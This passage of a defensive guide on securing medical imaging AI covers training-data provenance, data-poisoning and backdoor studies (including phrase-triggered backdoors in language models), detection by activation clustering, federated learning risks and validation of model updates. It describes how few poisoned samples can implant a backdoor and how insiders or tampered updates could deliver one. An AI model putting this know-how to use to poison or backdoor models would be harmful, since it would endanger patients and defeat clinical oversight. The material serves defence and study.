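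Problems are most likely where the manufacturer or the hospital depends on the other for protection. Suppose the pneumothorax tool accepts images over an unencrypted connection because the manufacturer expects the hospital to encrypt the network, while the hospital assumes that an authorised medical device handles encryption itself. Each plan looks reasonable, but the images travel unprotected. The FDA recommends that manufacturers transfer a risk to users only after assessing it and giving them all the relevant information, including what will happen when support for the product ends. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for a written list of these transferred risks and assign each one an owner in its threat model.

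The AI platform complicates this division because the company that runs it may be neither the manufacturer nor the hospital. In the example table, the PACS manager checks the signature on each new model file. If the platform company installs updates remotely overnight, the PACS manager may not see the file until after the tool has started using it. The contract should therefore specify who verifies an update, who can stop it and how soon each party must tell the others about a suspected break-in.

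## Checking where training data came from and whether it was altered

The example hospital has never seen the images used to train its pneumothorax tool, so the developer, usually the manufacturer, has to check them. A hospital that trains its own model has to do the same checks, and one that supplies images to someone else has to do some of them.

### The procedure for each batch

Suppose a manufacturer is building a training set of 1,000,000 chest X-rays, 20,000 from each of 50 hospitals. When a batch arrives, the manufacturer records who sent it, which scanners produced it, the legal basis for using it (such as patient consent) and everything done to the files since. Each image needs a code that the sending hospital can match to the original examination. The hospital would find no match for a synthetic X-ray, because it didn't come from an examination.

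The manufacturer then hashes every file and compares the results with a list that the hospital sent separately. De-identification, which removes details that reveal who the patient is, changes the file and therefore its hash, so the hospital has to hash both the original and the de-identified copy. The manufacturer has to hash the images again whenever it resizes or converts them.

Next, the manufacturer puts all the hashes and labels into one list, which a named person signs digitally. Any later addition, removal or relabelling then invalidates the signature. The signer should not be able to edit labels, or one insider could alter the dataset and then approve it.

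Many people have a good reason to correct a label, so labels need tighter control than images. Each labeller should have a personal account with access only to their assigned cases. The system should record the old label, the new label, and the time and reason for each change. The manufacturer also compares labels with independent evidence, such as the radiologist's report or, for cancer, the pathology result. Software can do this for all one million images, leaving people to resolve only the disagreements.

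The test data should come from different hospitals and labellers than the training data, with separate access rights. Otherwise, someone could label tumours as normal in both sets, and the model's misses would count as correct. Before each retraining, the manufacturer verifies the signature again and lists every image and label that has changed since the last approved version.

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
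|---|---|---|
| Record of source, consent and handling | Images with no real examination behind them | False records from a dishonest supplier |
| Hashes on receipt | Changes in transit or storage | Changes before the first hash |
| Signed list of contents | Later additions, deletions and relabelling | Poison already present at signing |
| Restricted and logged label changes | Edits by the wrong person, or an odd pattern from one account | Wrong labels that an authorised person enters in the course of normal work |
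| Comparison with reports or pathology | Labels that contradict the patient's record | Altered images with correct labels, and mistakes in the reports |
| Separate test data | Poisoning that lowers accuracy | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test images |
| Recheck before retraining | Changes since the last approved version | Poison in the approved version |

Matching hashes and signatures don't show that a dataset's contents were sound, just as they don't for a model file. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* describes this limit for any dataset from a trusted source. Comparing labels with radiology reports is the most direct check on whether the contents are true, so a hospital buying a product should ask what share of the labels were checked this way and what the manufacturer did about disagreements.

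### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in January 2026, Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system, and that such attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time. They also say that this number does not depend on the size of the dataset, which would mean that collecting more data gives no protection. In their main example, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, or 0.025%, and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

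Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 earlier studies and ran no experiments themselves, so the claim depends on the work they cite. For convolutional neural networks, the type most common in imaging, their table lists 100 to 500 poisoned images, datasets of 10,000 to 1 million images and success rates of 70% to 95%. They attribute these figures to the 2019 journal version of a well-known study of backdoors. The 2017 version, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), used handwritten digits and photographs of traffic signs, and measured the poisoned data as a share of the training set. Another row cites a 2018 study for figures on vision transformers, a newer type of image model that researchers introduced about two years after that study. The table is therefore a poor source for precise numbers.

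Three other studies they cite are more informative. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests language models. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) poisons a model that learns to match photographs with captions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compares six attacks on image classifiers under equal conditions. For medical images, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) provides a small test on chest X-rays.

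| Study | Model and training data | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Classifier, 60,000 handwritten digits | 10%, or about 6,000 | Backdoor worked |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Classifier, 100,000 small photographs | 250 | 0% to 44% success, depending on the attack |
| Carlini and Terzis | Image–text model, 50,000 to 3 million web photographs | 300 | Similar strength at every dataset size |
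| Carlini and Terzis | The same | 75 | Weaker at 2 and 3 million |
| Souly and colleagues | Language models, 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 250 documents | Backdoor worked at every size |
| Tamang | Pneumonia classifier, 4,708 very small chest X-rays | 1%, or about 47 | 98.9% success |

The evidence that dataset size doesn't matter is strongest for language models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 of them, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They tested a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked in the largest models as well as in the smallest, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest training set. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

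For images, the closest evidence comes from Carlini and Terzis. Their result with 300 images supports the claim, but their result with 75 suggests that the threshold rises as the dataset grows. They also trained their model on captioned web photographs, which is quite different from training a classifier on labelled X-rays.

Schwarzschild and colleagues offer some evidence against the claim that the number of poisoned images alone determines whether an attack succeeds. They poisoned 1% of training sets of different sizes, so the larger sets contained more poisoned images. If the claim were true, success should have risen steadily with size, but they found no consistent trend. Abtahi and colleagues reasonably cite this study to argue that percentages are misleading, but the same result also counts against using a fixed number. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested a model that handles images and text,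 and found that triggers that did poorly at 1% poisoning became reliable at about 5%. This doesn't show whether the share or the number matters, because poisoning a larger share of one dataset also means poisoning more examples.

Backdoors work in medical imaging models. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues planted one in a chest X-ray classifier by adding training images with a few altered pixels, and the classifier still reached an AUROC of up to 0.85 on clean images. An attacker may need far fewer than 100 poisoned images when the training set is small, as Tamang's 47 images show. This matters because many developers now adapt a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with a little data of their own. *BAPLe* (2024) describes conventional backdoors as often impractical in medical imaging because they need a lot of extra data, and instead attacks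 this adaptation stage. In *BAPLe++* (2026), developers adapt a model with 32 images per class and the attacker poisons 5% of them, which could mean as few as three images in a two-class task. However, the attacker also needs influence over the adaptation process itself.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N/n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. In a dataset of a million images, the limit would be about 200 for a finding that takes 5,000 examples to learn, and about 2,000 for one that takes 500. If the conjecture is right, a larger dataset can help a developer who uses a good defence, and unusual presentations of a disease are easier to poison than common ones.

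None of these experiments varies the size of the dataset for a medical imaging model. The claim that size is irrelevant is well supported for language models, partly supported for image–text models and unproven for the classifiers in most radiology products. A manufacturer should still plan for an attacker who needs only a few hundred images, because the evidence doesn't rule this out and the consequences of being wrong are serious.

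### Finding poisoned images by random checks

If a dataset of *N* images contains *k* poisoned ones, and a reviewer checks *n* images at random, the chance that the check includes at least one poisoned image is:

1 − (1 − *k/N*)^*n*

If *k* of *N* training images are poisoned, the chance that a randomly chosen image is clean is 1 − *k/N*, and the chance that all *n* images in a random sample are clean is (1 − *k/N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 250 poisoned images in 1,000,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 12,000 images, which would take a radiologist 400 hours at two minutes per image.

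Even then, the reviewer must recognise the poisoned image. If they would spot only half of the poisoned images they see, *k/N* in the formula has to be halved.

| Images checked | Chance of finding one if the reviewer spots all | If the reviewer spots half | If the reviewer spots 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 71% | 46% | 12% |
| 12,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 24,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

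The right-hand column may well be the realistic one. A check of 12,000 images would include about three poisoned ones on average. If 5% of the labels are wrong for innocent reasons, it would also include about 600 ordinary mistakes. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* reports that as many as 30% of labels in some datasets are accidentally wrong. A reviewer who finds a pneumothorax labelled as normal will probably correct the label without investigating further, so the manufacturer should look for patterns among the errors, such as a cluster from one labeller, scanner or type of patient.

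Checking each batch as it arrives is more efficient when the poisoned images are concentrated in one batch. If all 250 come from one hospital, they make up 1.25% of its 20,000 images, and a check of 240 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Doing this for all 50 hospitals means checking 12,000 images, so it saves no work the first time. It saves work at retraining, when the manufacturer may have only one new batch to check. An attacker could avoid detection by adding a few images to each batch over several years.

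### Statistical screening and limits on contributors

Statistical screening examines every image, so it avoids the sampling problem. The developer trains the model and then looks at its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each training image. Poisoned images may produce unusual activations even when they look normal to a person. Tamang tested two established methods. Spectral signature analysis ranks the images in each class by how far they stand out along the main direction in which the activations vary. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it makes up at most 35% of the class.

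On the chest X-rays, clustering caught more than 99% of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate and raised no false alarms on clean data. On a set of 50,000 everyday photographs with 10% poisoning, it caught none, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Half of the target class was poisoned at that rate, so the poisoned images were probably too large a group to flag. Spectral analysis also did little better than chance, and Tamang has no explanation for this.

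We can infer little from these results about a careful attacker. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image only 28 pixels wide, and the lowest poisoning rate was 1%, 40 times the 0.025% in the example. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that detectors do worse when the attacker poisons only as much data as the backdoor needs than at the much higher rates used in the studies that introduced the detectors.

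Screening can also flag many clean images. In two of Tamang's five runs on clean photographs, clustering flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images for no known reason. In a million X-rays, 3% would be 30,000. If those 30,000 included all 250 poisoned images, a reviewer would need to check only about 360 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one in the sample, compared with 12,000 from the whole dataset. Even an imprecise screen is therefore worth running before a random check, provided it catches the poisoned images. The developer has to run it because it requires the training images as well as the model.

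Limiting how many images each contributor can add can make poisoning harder, even if nobody can recognise the poisoned images. If an attacker needs 250 images and no contributor can add more than 100, the attacker needs at least three accomplices or false identities. But a dataset of a million images would then need at least 10,000 contributors. A limit of 20,000 images per hospital would stop any one hospital from dominating the dataset, but an attacker could still add all 250 images through a single hospital.

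The idea works better for labels. If two people must label each image independently and the system pairs them at random, one dishonest labeller can't change a label. Two dishonest labellers out of 50 would share about 800 of the million images. If 1% of the images show a pneumothorax, as in the example hospital, the pair could pass off only about eight pneumothoraces as normal. However, labelling costs twice as much.

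Label checks also force attackers to use more difficult methods. In Tamang's experiment, every poisoned image was an X-ray of pneumonia labeled "normal", so comparing the labels with the original reports could have exposed the attack. The attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues compared left the labels correct and altered the images only slightly, so this check would miss them. But those attacks were also much less reliable. With 250 poisoned images, both backdoor attacks failed completely in models trained from scratch, and the 44% came from an attack aimed at a single image. Attack methods have improved since 2020, so the difference may now be smaller, but label checks are still worthwhile because they block the easiest attacks.

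### Public datasets, labelling contractors and insiders

Public datasets save developers a lot of time, but developers don't control how they were made. The large public chest X-ray collections come from known hospitals, which makes them safer than photographs that anyone can post online. However, software extracted many of their labels from reports, and copies circulate on other websites. A developer should download the original version, compare its hash with the publisher's, and have radiologists relabel a sample. Because several manufacturers may use the same collection, poisoned data in it could affect competing products, and a hospital comparing two tools might find that both give the same wrong answer.

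The provenance record should also cover any model the developer started from. Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs and then retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained classifier was 74.9% accurate on ordinary images but only 61.6% on images with the trigger. A developer could therefore check all its own X-rays and still inherit a backdoor from a model it downloaded.

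Labelling contractors may employ people the manufacturer never meets. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate these firms, although the practicality of this has been studied less than that of poisoning public web pages. The manufacturer can include unmarked cases with known answers and compare error rates by person and by type of case. It should also let contractors view images but not alter or upload them. They could then change only labels, so a backdoor would need a trigger already in the images, such as a scanner's text marker.

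Insiders are harder to stop because their access is legitimate. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could add poisoned samples during their normal work and without access to the model's code. In one scenario, a pneumonia model is continually retrained on images from PACS, and someone with PACS access adds 250 to 300 poisoned images. A hospital with such a system should hold new images in a separate area until they pass the checks, and require a second person to release them.

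Abtahi and colleagues also warn hospitals not to assume that a model they build themselves is safer, since insiders can poison its data just as easily and hospitals usually have less security expertise than large vendors. The warning is reasonable, but a hospital holds the original reports, pathology results and access logs, so it can investigate a suspicious label in minutes, while a manufacturer may have to request the records from another organisation and wait.

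### Federated learning

Federated learning trains one model across several hospitals without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own images and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, updates the model and repeats the process. Patients' images never leave the hospital, so the organiser can't hash them, compare their labels with reports or check a random sample.

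In federated learning, one compromised hospital can poison its images or alter its model update. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* tested such an attack on photographs of skin lesions, among other images. With one common network design, the attack succeeded on about 99% of images with the trigger. When the participants had similar data, accuracy on ordinary images was 78.0%, compared with 77.8% for the clean model, so checking for a drop in accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

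The server can limit how much each hospital changes the model. Norm clipping shrinks any update larger than a set size. Robust aggregation replaces the simple average with a method less influenced by extreme values, such as the median. Both methods apply to updates rather than images, and an attacker can respond by keeping each update within the normal range. Abtahi and colleagues call robust aggregation inadequate against sophisticated attacks but still recommend it as the main defence for federated learning, presumably because the alternatives are no better.

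They also argue that federated learning makes poisoning harder to attribute to a particular hospital. This depends partly on how the organisers set up the system. If the server keeps each hospital's updates, investigators can retrain without one hospital at a time and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. Some systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined update, so that nobody can reconstruct patient data from a single hospital's contribution. This also removes the evidence that investigators would need.

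Federated learning helps with label checks because each hospital can compare its images with full, identifiable records, but a compromised hospital would be checking itself. The organisers could require an outside auditor to visit each site, or have the hospitals audit one another, and accept updates only from sites with a current signed list of contents. A hospital could still train on one dataset and show the auditor another, so the limits on updates are still necessary.

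### Whether privacy rules make poisoning harder to trace

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, while protecting patients, also help attackers who poison training data. Someone may need to link records across many people and hospitals to notice that a model fails for one group of patients. HIPAA and the GDPR, the main US and EU privacy laws, attach conditions to such analysis, and the authors say most institutions avoid running it on identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. They estimate that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and for years in some systems. These figures are expert judgement because there are no confirmed cases from which to measure a delay.

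De-identification causes a similar problem before training, because privacy staff are often right to remove the details that would help to trace a poisoned image. A manufacturer that receives an X-ray without a name, date or examination number can't look up the report to check the label. De-identification also can't safely remove everything. Kelly and colleagues point out that an image's metadata can identify the patient, and that some scans contain enough information to reconstruct a face.

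Privacy law may permit more checking than hospitals assume. Abtahi and colleagues accept that HIPAA and the GDPR both allow data processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the difficulties as operational hurdles rather than legal barriers. Kelly and colleagues note that the GDPR, like HIPAA, also requires organisations to protect the integrity of personal data. A hospital that ignores altered records to avoid a privacy risk may therefore be creating another legal problem.

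Most of the checks don't require the manufacturer to know who the patients are. For example, if 40 suspicious images came from hospital 17, the manufacturer can send their codes back to the hospital. Staff there can then look up the examinations, compare the labels with the reports and find out who exported the files. The manufacturer learns only which labels were wrong. Hospitals can also share counts of missed cases by scanner and software version without sharing any patient's record.

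A hospital can check a suspicious image against the original record only if the key linking the dataset's codes to the examinations still exists. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, so a developer has a legal incentive to ask for images that no one can trace. A coded dataset generally remains personal data for the hospital that holds the key, and the hospital can end the resulting duties by destroying the key. The contract should therefore require the hospital to keep the key securely for as long as any product trained on the images is in use, and to answer tracing requests within a fixed time.

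## Testing a model before it is used on patients and after each update

Before the example hospital uses the finished model on patients, a sensible first step is to verify the supplier's signature and the model's hash, then review the software bill of materials. These checks are quick, and doing them first keeps the hospital from spending a month testing the wrong file. The hospital then tests the model on local cases against limits agreed beforehand and runs it in shadow mode (on live cases, with its results hidden from clinicians). If the results are acceptable, it approves the model and records the exact version. Each update goes through the same steps.

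Local testing would be worthwhile even if nobody attacked a model. Only 33 (5%) of 717 FDA-authorised radiology AI devices with submission documents had been tested prospectively, on new cases as they arrived, according to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*.

### The ACR-SIIM practice parameter

The most detailed US guidance on organising this work is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The ICE Community reported that the College's Council approved it at the annual meeting in May 2026. It is educational and does not set a legal standard of care.

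The College recommends that each practice set up a governance group to oversee AI from selection to retirement. At least one member should be a physician who can read the images without the AI, and the others should come from fields such as IT, medical physics, data science and law. Members should be impartial about the product they are reviewing. The clinical champion, who asks for the tool, should not belong to the group, and a manufacturer would not be expected to join discussions about deploying its own model. These rules address ordinary conflicts of interest, but they also help against tampering, because an insider who had altered a model, or taken money to get it installed, would find it harder to also approve it.

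The practice also keeps an inventory of every model in use, recording each model's version, deployment date, intended purpose, acceptance test results, monitoring data and the rules for routing images to it and results from it. The example hospital should add the software bill of materials, the name of any base model and the hashes of the model and settings files, because a version number alone is weak evidence that nobody has replaced a file.

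For acceptance testing, local experts evaluate the model on local data using measures they agreed on in advance. They may do this in a sandbox, which has no connection to the systems used for patient care, or after releasing the model to a few users. Shadow mode falls between the two because the model runs on live cases but its results can't influence anyone.

The American College of Radiology's practice parameter contains very little about deliberate attack. The College recommends encryption, restricted access, multi-factor login where feasible and auditable logs of the data that AI tools access, mostly to protect patients' privacy. The parameter doesn't cover poisoned or altered models, signatures, hashes or software bills of materials, and it doesn't recommend repeating the acceptance test after an update. A hospital that followed all of its advice could therefore still run a substituted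 model file for years.

The parameter also excludes AI that runs only on the scanner, such as software that reconstructs CT images. This is a large category. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 399 of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list (24.7%) under the codes for imaging systems. The hospital should include scanner software in the same inventory because tampering can start there too.

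### Checking the file and its components

The PACS manager verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key, the openly shared counterpart of the secret key used to create the signature. The hospital should get the public key separately from the software, for example when it signs the contract, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace a key there too.

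The signature should cover the settings as well as the model. The highest-scoring attack in the hospital's threat model changes only the settings, so the hash of the model file would still match. The FDA recommends that devices check the authenticity of software and configuration before running them, and refuse any update whose signature is missing or wrong.

If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the hospital has no model file to check. It can ask the supplier to send the model's hash with every result, so that an unannounced change would show up as a different hash. This check still depends on the supplier's honesty and the security of its servers.

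The next step is to review the software bill of materials. The FDA recommends that manufacturers make it available to users continuously and in machine-readable form, which lets the IT security lead compare it automatically with public lists of vulnerabilities. In the first review, the lead looks for components that have known flaws or that nobody maintains any more. At later updates, it is more informative to compare the new list with the old one. If an update that supposedly only improves accuracy also adds a remote-access component, the manufacturer should explain why.

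The manufacturer writes the list, so it may omit something an attacker added later. It may also cover only conventional software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe AI models and datasets as well, so a hospital can reasonably ask the manufacturer to include the base model.

### Testing on local cases

Only about 1% of the example hospital's chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, so a random sample of 300 would contain about three. To measure how often the tool misses a pneumothorax, the hospital needs roughly 300 X-rays that show one, about seven months' worth from its archive. It also needs several hundred X-rays without a pneumothorax to measure false alarms.

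Suppose the governance group agrees to reject the tool if it finds fewer than 85% of pneumothoraces. The tool finds 270 of the 300, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%, so it passes, but not by much.

The group should also set a limit for each scanner. If 15 of the 300 cases come from a portable machine and the tool misses all 15, it could still pass with 85.5% overall by finding 90% of the rest. The overall figure would hide this failure, whether an unfamiliar image format or a backdoor caused it. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but missing all of them would be hard to attribute to chance.

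The hospital should keep its test cases private, because a supplier that had seen them, or an attacker working inside the supplier, could tune the model to pass.

In four weeks of shadow mode, the tool would analyse about 3,800 X-rays, of which about 40 would show a pneumothorax, too few to measure sensitivity well. If the tool found 36 of the 40, measured sensitivity would again be 90%, but the confidence interval would be 77% to 96%. Shadow mode is better for checking whether images from every scanner reach the tool and results return to the right patient.

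Shadow mode also exposes the model to details that may be missing from the archive test, because the model receives images exactly as it would in clinical use. The American College of Radiology recommends de-identifying acceptance test data to the US Safe Harbor standard where feasible, which removes patient numbers, most dates and device serial numbers. This protects privacy, but any of those details could trigger a backdoor.

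### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Suppose another tool makes no mistakes in 300 cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases.)

A test result applies only to cases like the ones tested, so it provides no evidence about a backdoor whose trigger is absent from them. A test is more likely to include the trigger if the trigger is common.

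| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 300 cases include it | Chance that 3,000 cases include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 X-rays | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |
| Only in images the attacker alters later | 0% | 0% |

A larger test is more likely to include triggers that occur naturally, such as a scanner's tag, but it can't include a pattern that the attacker will add later to chosen patients' images. Even if a trigger does appear in the test, staff may not notice it. A tool that misses 10% of pneumothoraces will miss about 30 in a test with 300 pneumothorax cases, and one more miss caused by the trigger would look much like the rest.

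The hospital can extend its test without finding more patients. For example, it could take 60 X-rays that the tool read correctly and rerun each with five different scanner names in the DICOM data, giving 300 runs. The presence of a pneumothorax doesn't depend on the scanner's name, so a changed answer needs an explanation. Staff could do the same with dates and patient numbers. This tests only for triggers that staff think of, and it doesn't test for patterns in the pixels.

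### Adversarial testing and what to ask for

In adversarial testing, specialists try to make the model fail. They run evasion attacks of increasing strength and record how much they have to change an image before the model's answer changes. They can also look for a backdoor by computing the smallest pattern that, when added to X-rays from many patients, makes the model give the same wrong answer. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. These searches work better for some triggers than others, so finding nothing is reassuring but does not rule out a backdoor.

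The most thorough tests require access to the model's weights, so the manufacturer or a team it hires normally has to do them. An outside team has less reason to be lenient. The FDA recommends that penetration test reports cover the testers' independence and expertise, as well as the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. Hospitals can ask for the same details about adversarial tests.

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) call for regulators to require adversarial testing in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*. In their small experiment on images of skin lesions, adversarial training cut the success rate of evasion attacks by 58% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12%. These figures may not carry over to X-rays, but a hospital should ask for both the attack success rate and the accuracy on unaltered images. It should also ask which attacks the testers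 used, because a manufacturer could make a model look resistant by testing it against a weak attack.

Pal and colleagues, Tamang and *BAPLe++* all attacked research models, so their results don't show how well a particular cleared product would resist attack. The hospital should ask the supplier for any tests, published or not, of the exact version it is buying. Public summaries may not help much, since only 91 (54.2%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had summaries that mentioned cybersecurity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

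Hospitals should also ask when the tool is known to fail. Manufacturers' evidence often leaves out specific failure conditions and gives a single accuracy figure instead of a range, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies.

| Reasonable request | What a useful answer contains |
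|---|---|
| MDS2, a standard security disclosure form | Answers for the current version, including how it receives updates |
| Penetration test summary | Who did the test, whether it included the update server, and what remains unfixed |
| Adversarial test summary | Attacks tried, size of the changes, and accuracy with and without an attack |
| Known failure conditions | Specific scanners, patients or image types on which the tool does badly |
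| Update terms | Notice period, the hospital's right to delay, and how to return to the old version |

A manufacturer can fairly refuse to share its model's weights or a full list of unfixed weaknesses, because an attacker could also use them. A reasonable compromise is to let the hospital read the test report under a confidentiality agreement. If the manufacturer has done no adversarial testing, the hospital may still buy the tool, but it should list the lack of testing among the remaining risks in its threat model.

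### How updates open a route for tampering

Manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, as *AEGIS* explains, so the hash of the model file shouldn't change between updates. An update is a good time for an attacker to introduce an altered model, because everyone expects a new file, new components and slightly different answers.

With updates, as with the first delivery, one intrusion at the manufacturer could reach every hospital that uses the tool. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid malicious code in its updates. The company then signed the updates and sent them to thousands of customers, so a signature check would not have detected the tampering.

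An attacker could also send an old version that has a valid signature but contains a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. The FDA therefore recommends signing version numbers and blocking downgrades unless they are absolutely necessary for safety.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But it can describe the changes it foresees in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), included in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission. The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

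Suppose the manufacturer of the pneumothorax tool wants to retrain it every year and make it work with new scanners. The plan lists these changes and specifies whether updates are automatic and whether every hospital gets the same one. It also sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests that a new version must pass and how it will be released. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the release procedures should cover cybersecurity validation, notices to users, monitoring and criteria for rollback. Adding a new claim, such as detecting rib fractures, would generally need a new submission.

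*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. These tests, like any accuracy test, could still miss a backdoor.

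In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA recommended comparing each new model with both the original and the last modified version. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a tool that lost one percentage point of sensitivity at each update could fall from 90% to 85% over five updates without any single comparison showing a large drop. An attacker could exploit this by degrading the model slightly at each update.

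Few devices have a PCCP so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found PCCPs for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with PCCPs, 22 of them cleared in 2025. These counts are approximate because the FDA's database and its device summaries conflicted for nine of the 34. The number will probably grow. The FDA suggested PCCPs as an alternative when it rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from review, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

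PCCPs make tampering slightly easier because the FDA no longer reviews each change listed in the plan. The added risk is probably small, since FDA reviewers mainly assess the manufacturer's evidence and would be unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor. A more practical problem is that hospitals may not know when the model has changed. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, among devices with a published plan for notifying users, 70% used revised labelling or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital that relies on revised instructions might use a new model on X-rays for weeks before noticing the change.

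When every hospital has the same model file, they can compare hashes and spot one that doesn't match. This doesn't work under a plan that allows different changes at different hospitals, because the hashes will differ anyway. The manufacturer then has to sign each site's version separately and tell the hospital which hash to expect.

The EU's AI Act also allows changes that the manufacturer defined in its first conformity assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The proposed revision of the MDR would also introduce PCCPs, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* explains.

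### Signed updates, staged release and rollback

Signing makes it much harder for an outsider to substitute a file. Staged release limits the damage if the signed file is itself bad, as it was at SolarWinds. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends staged release where appropriate, along with version records and rules set in advance for stopping or rolling back.

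Suppose 100 hospitals like the example hospital use the pneumothorax tool, and a tampered update goes unnoticed for two weeks. If all 100 installed it at once, about 1,900 patients with a pneumothorax would be exposed. If five installed it first, the number would be about 96. Installing the update in stages works only if someone at those five hospitals is checking the tool, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could remain hidden until every hospital had the update.

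Hospital staff can run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and test both on the 300 acceptance cases. They should compare individual answers as well as totals. Both versions might find 270 pneumothoraces, but each might miss 12 that the other found. If 10 of the 12 new misses come from one scanner, the hospital should hold the update and call the manufacturer.

Not every update needs weeks of testing. Delaying a patch for a serious vulnerability leaves the system exposed. If the hashes of the model and settings haven't changed, the hospital can verify the signature, review the new bill of materials, rerun its stored cases and install the patch the same day. This is easier when manufacturers release security patches separately from new features, which the FDA advises them to consider.

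Rollback means returning to the previous version, so the hospital or platform company has to keep that version and its settings. The rule against downgrades can block a rollback. The FDA suggests that manufacturers could sign a special authorisation for exceptional cases where a downgrade is necessary. While the example hospital waits for this authorisation, it can switch the tool off, because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway.

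### Third-party and open-weight models

Some products rely on a model from another company, and some hospitals build tools from open-weight models, which anyone can download. With an open-weight model, the hospital can record the hash, keep the same version indefinitely and give outside testers full access. A closed model that the hospital reaches over the internet usually allows none of this. But the hospital can't tell from an open model's weights what was in its training data, and there may be no supplier to ask.

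Developers may adapt a medical foundation model with a learned prompt, a small set of numbers that steers the model without changing its weights. This prompt also needs checking, because the attack in *BAPLe++* hides a backdoor in it. The attacker could prepare the prompt as a service for a hospital or post it in a public repository, and the hash of the underlying model would still match. The researchers moved backdoored prompts between four models, using six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. The backdoor carried over in some combinations but not others, so switching to a different base model doesn't reliably remove it.

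They also tested a repair that doesn't require retraining the whole model. The defender uses a small set of clean, labelled images to train a new prompt that stays accurate but differs from the suspect one. This reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than blurring, compressing or otherwise filtering the input images. The new prompt can't be expected to remove a backdoor in the model's own weights.

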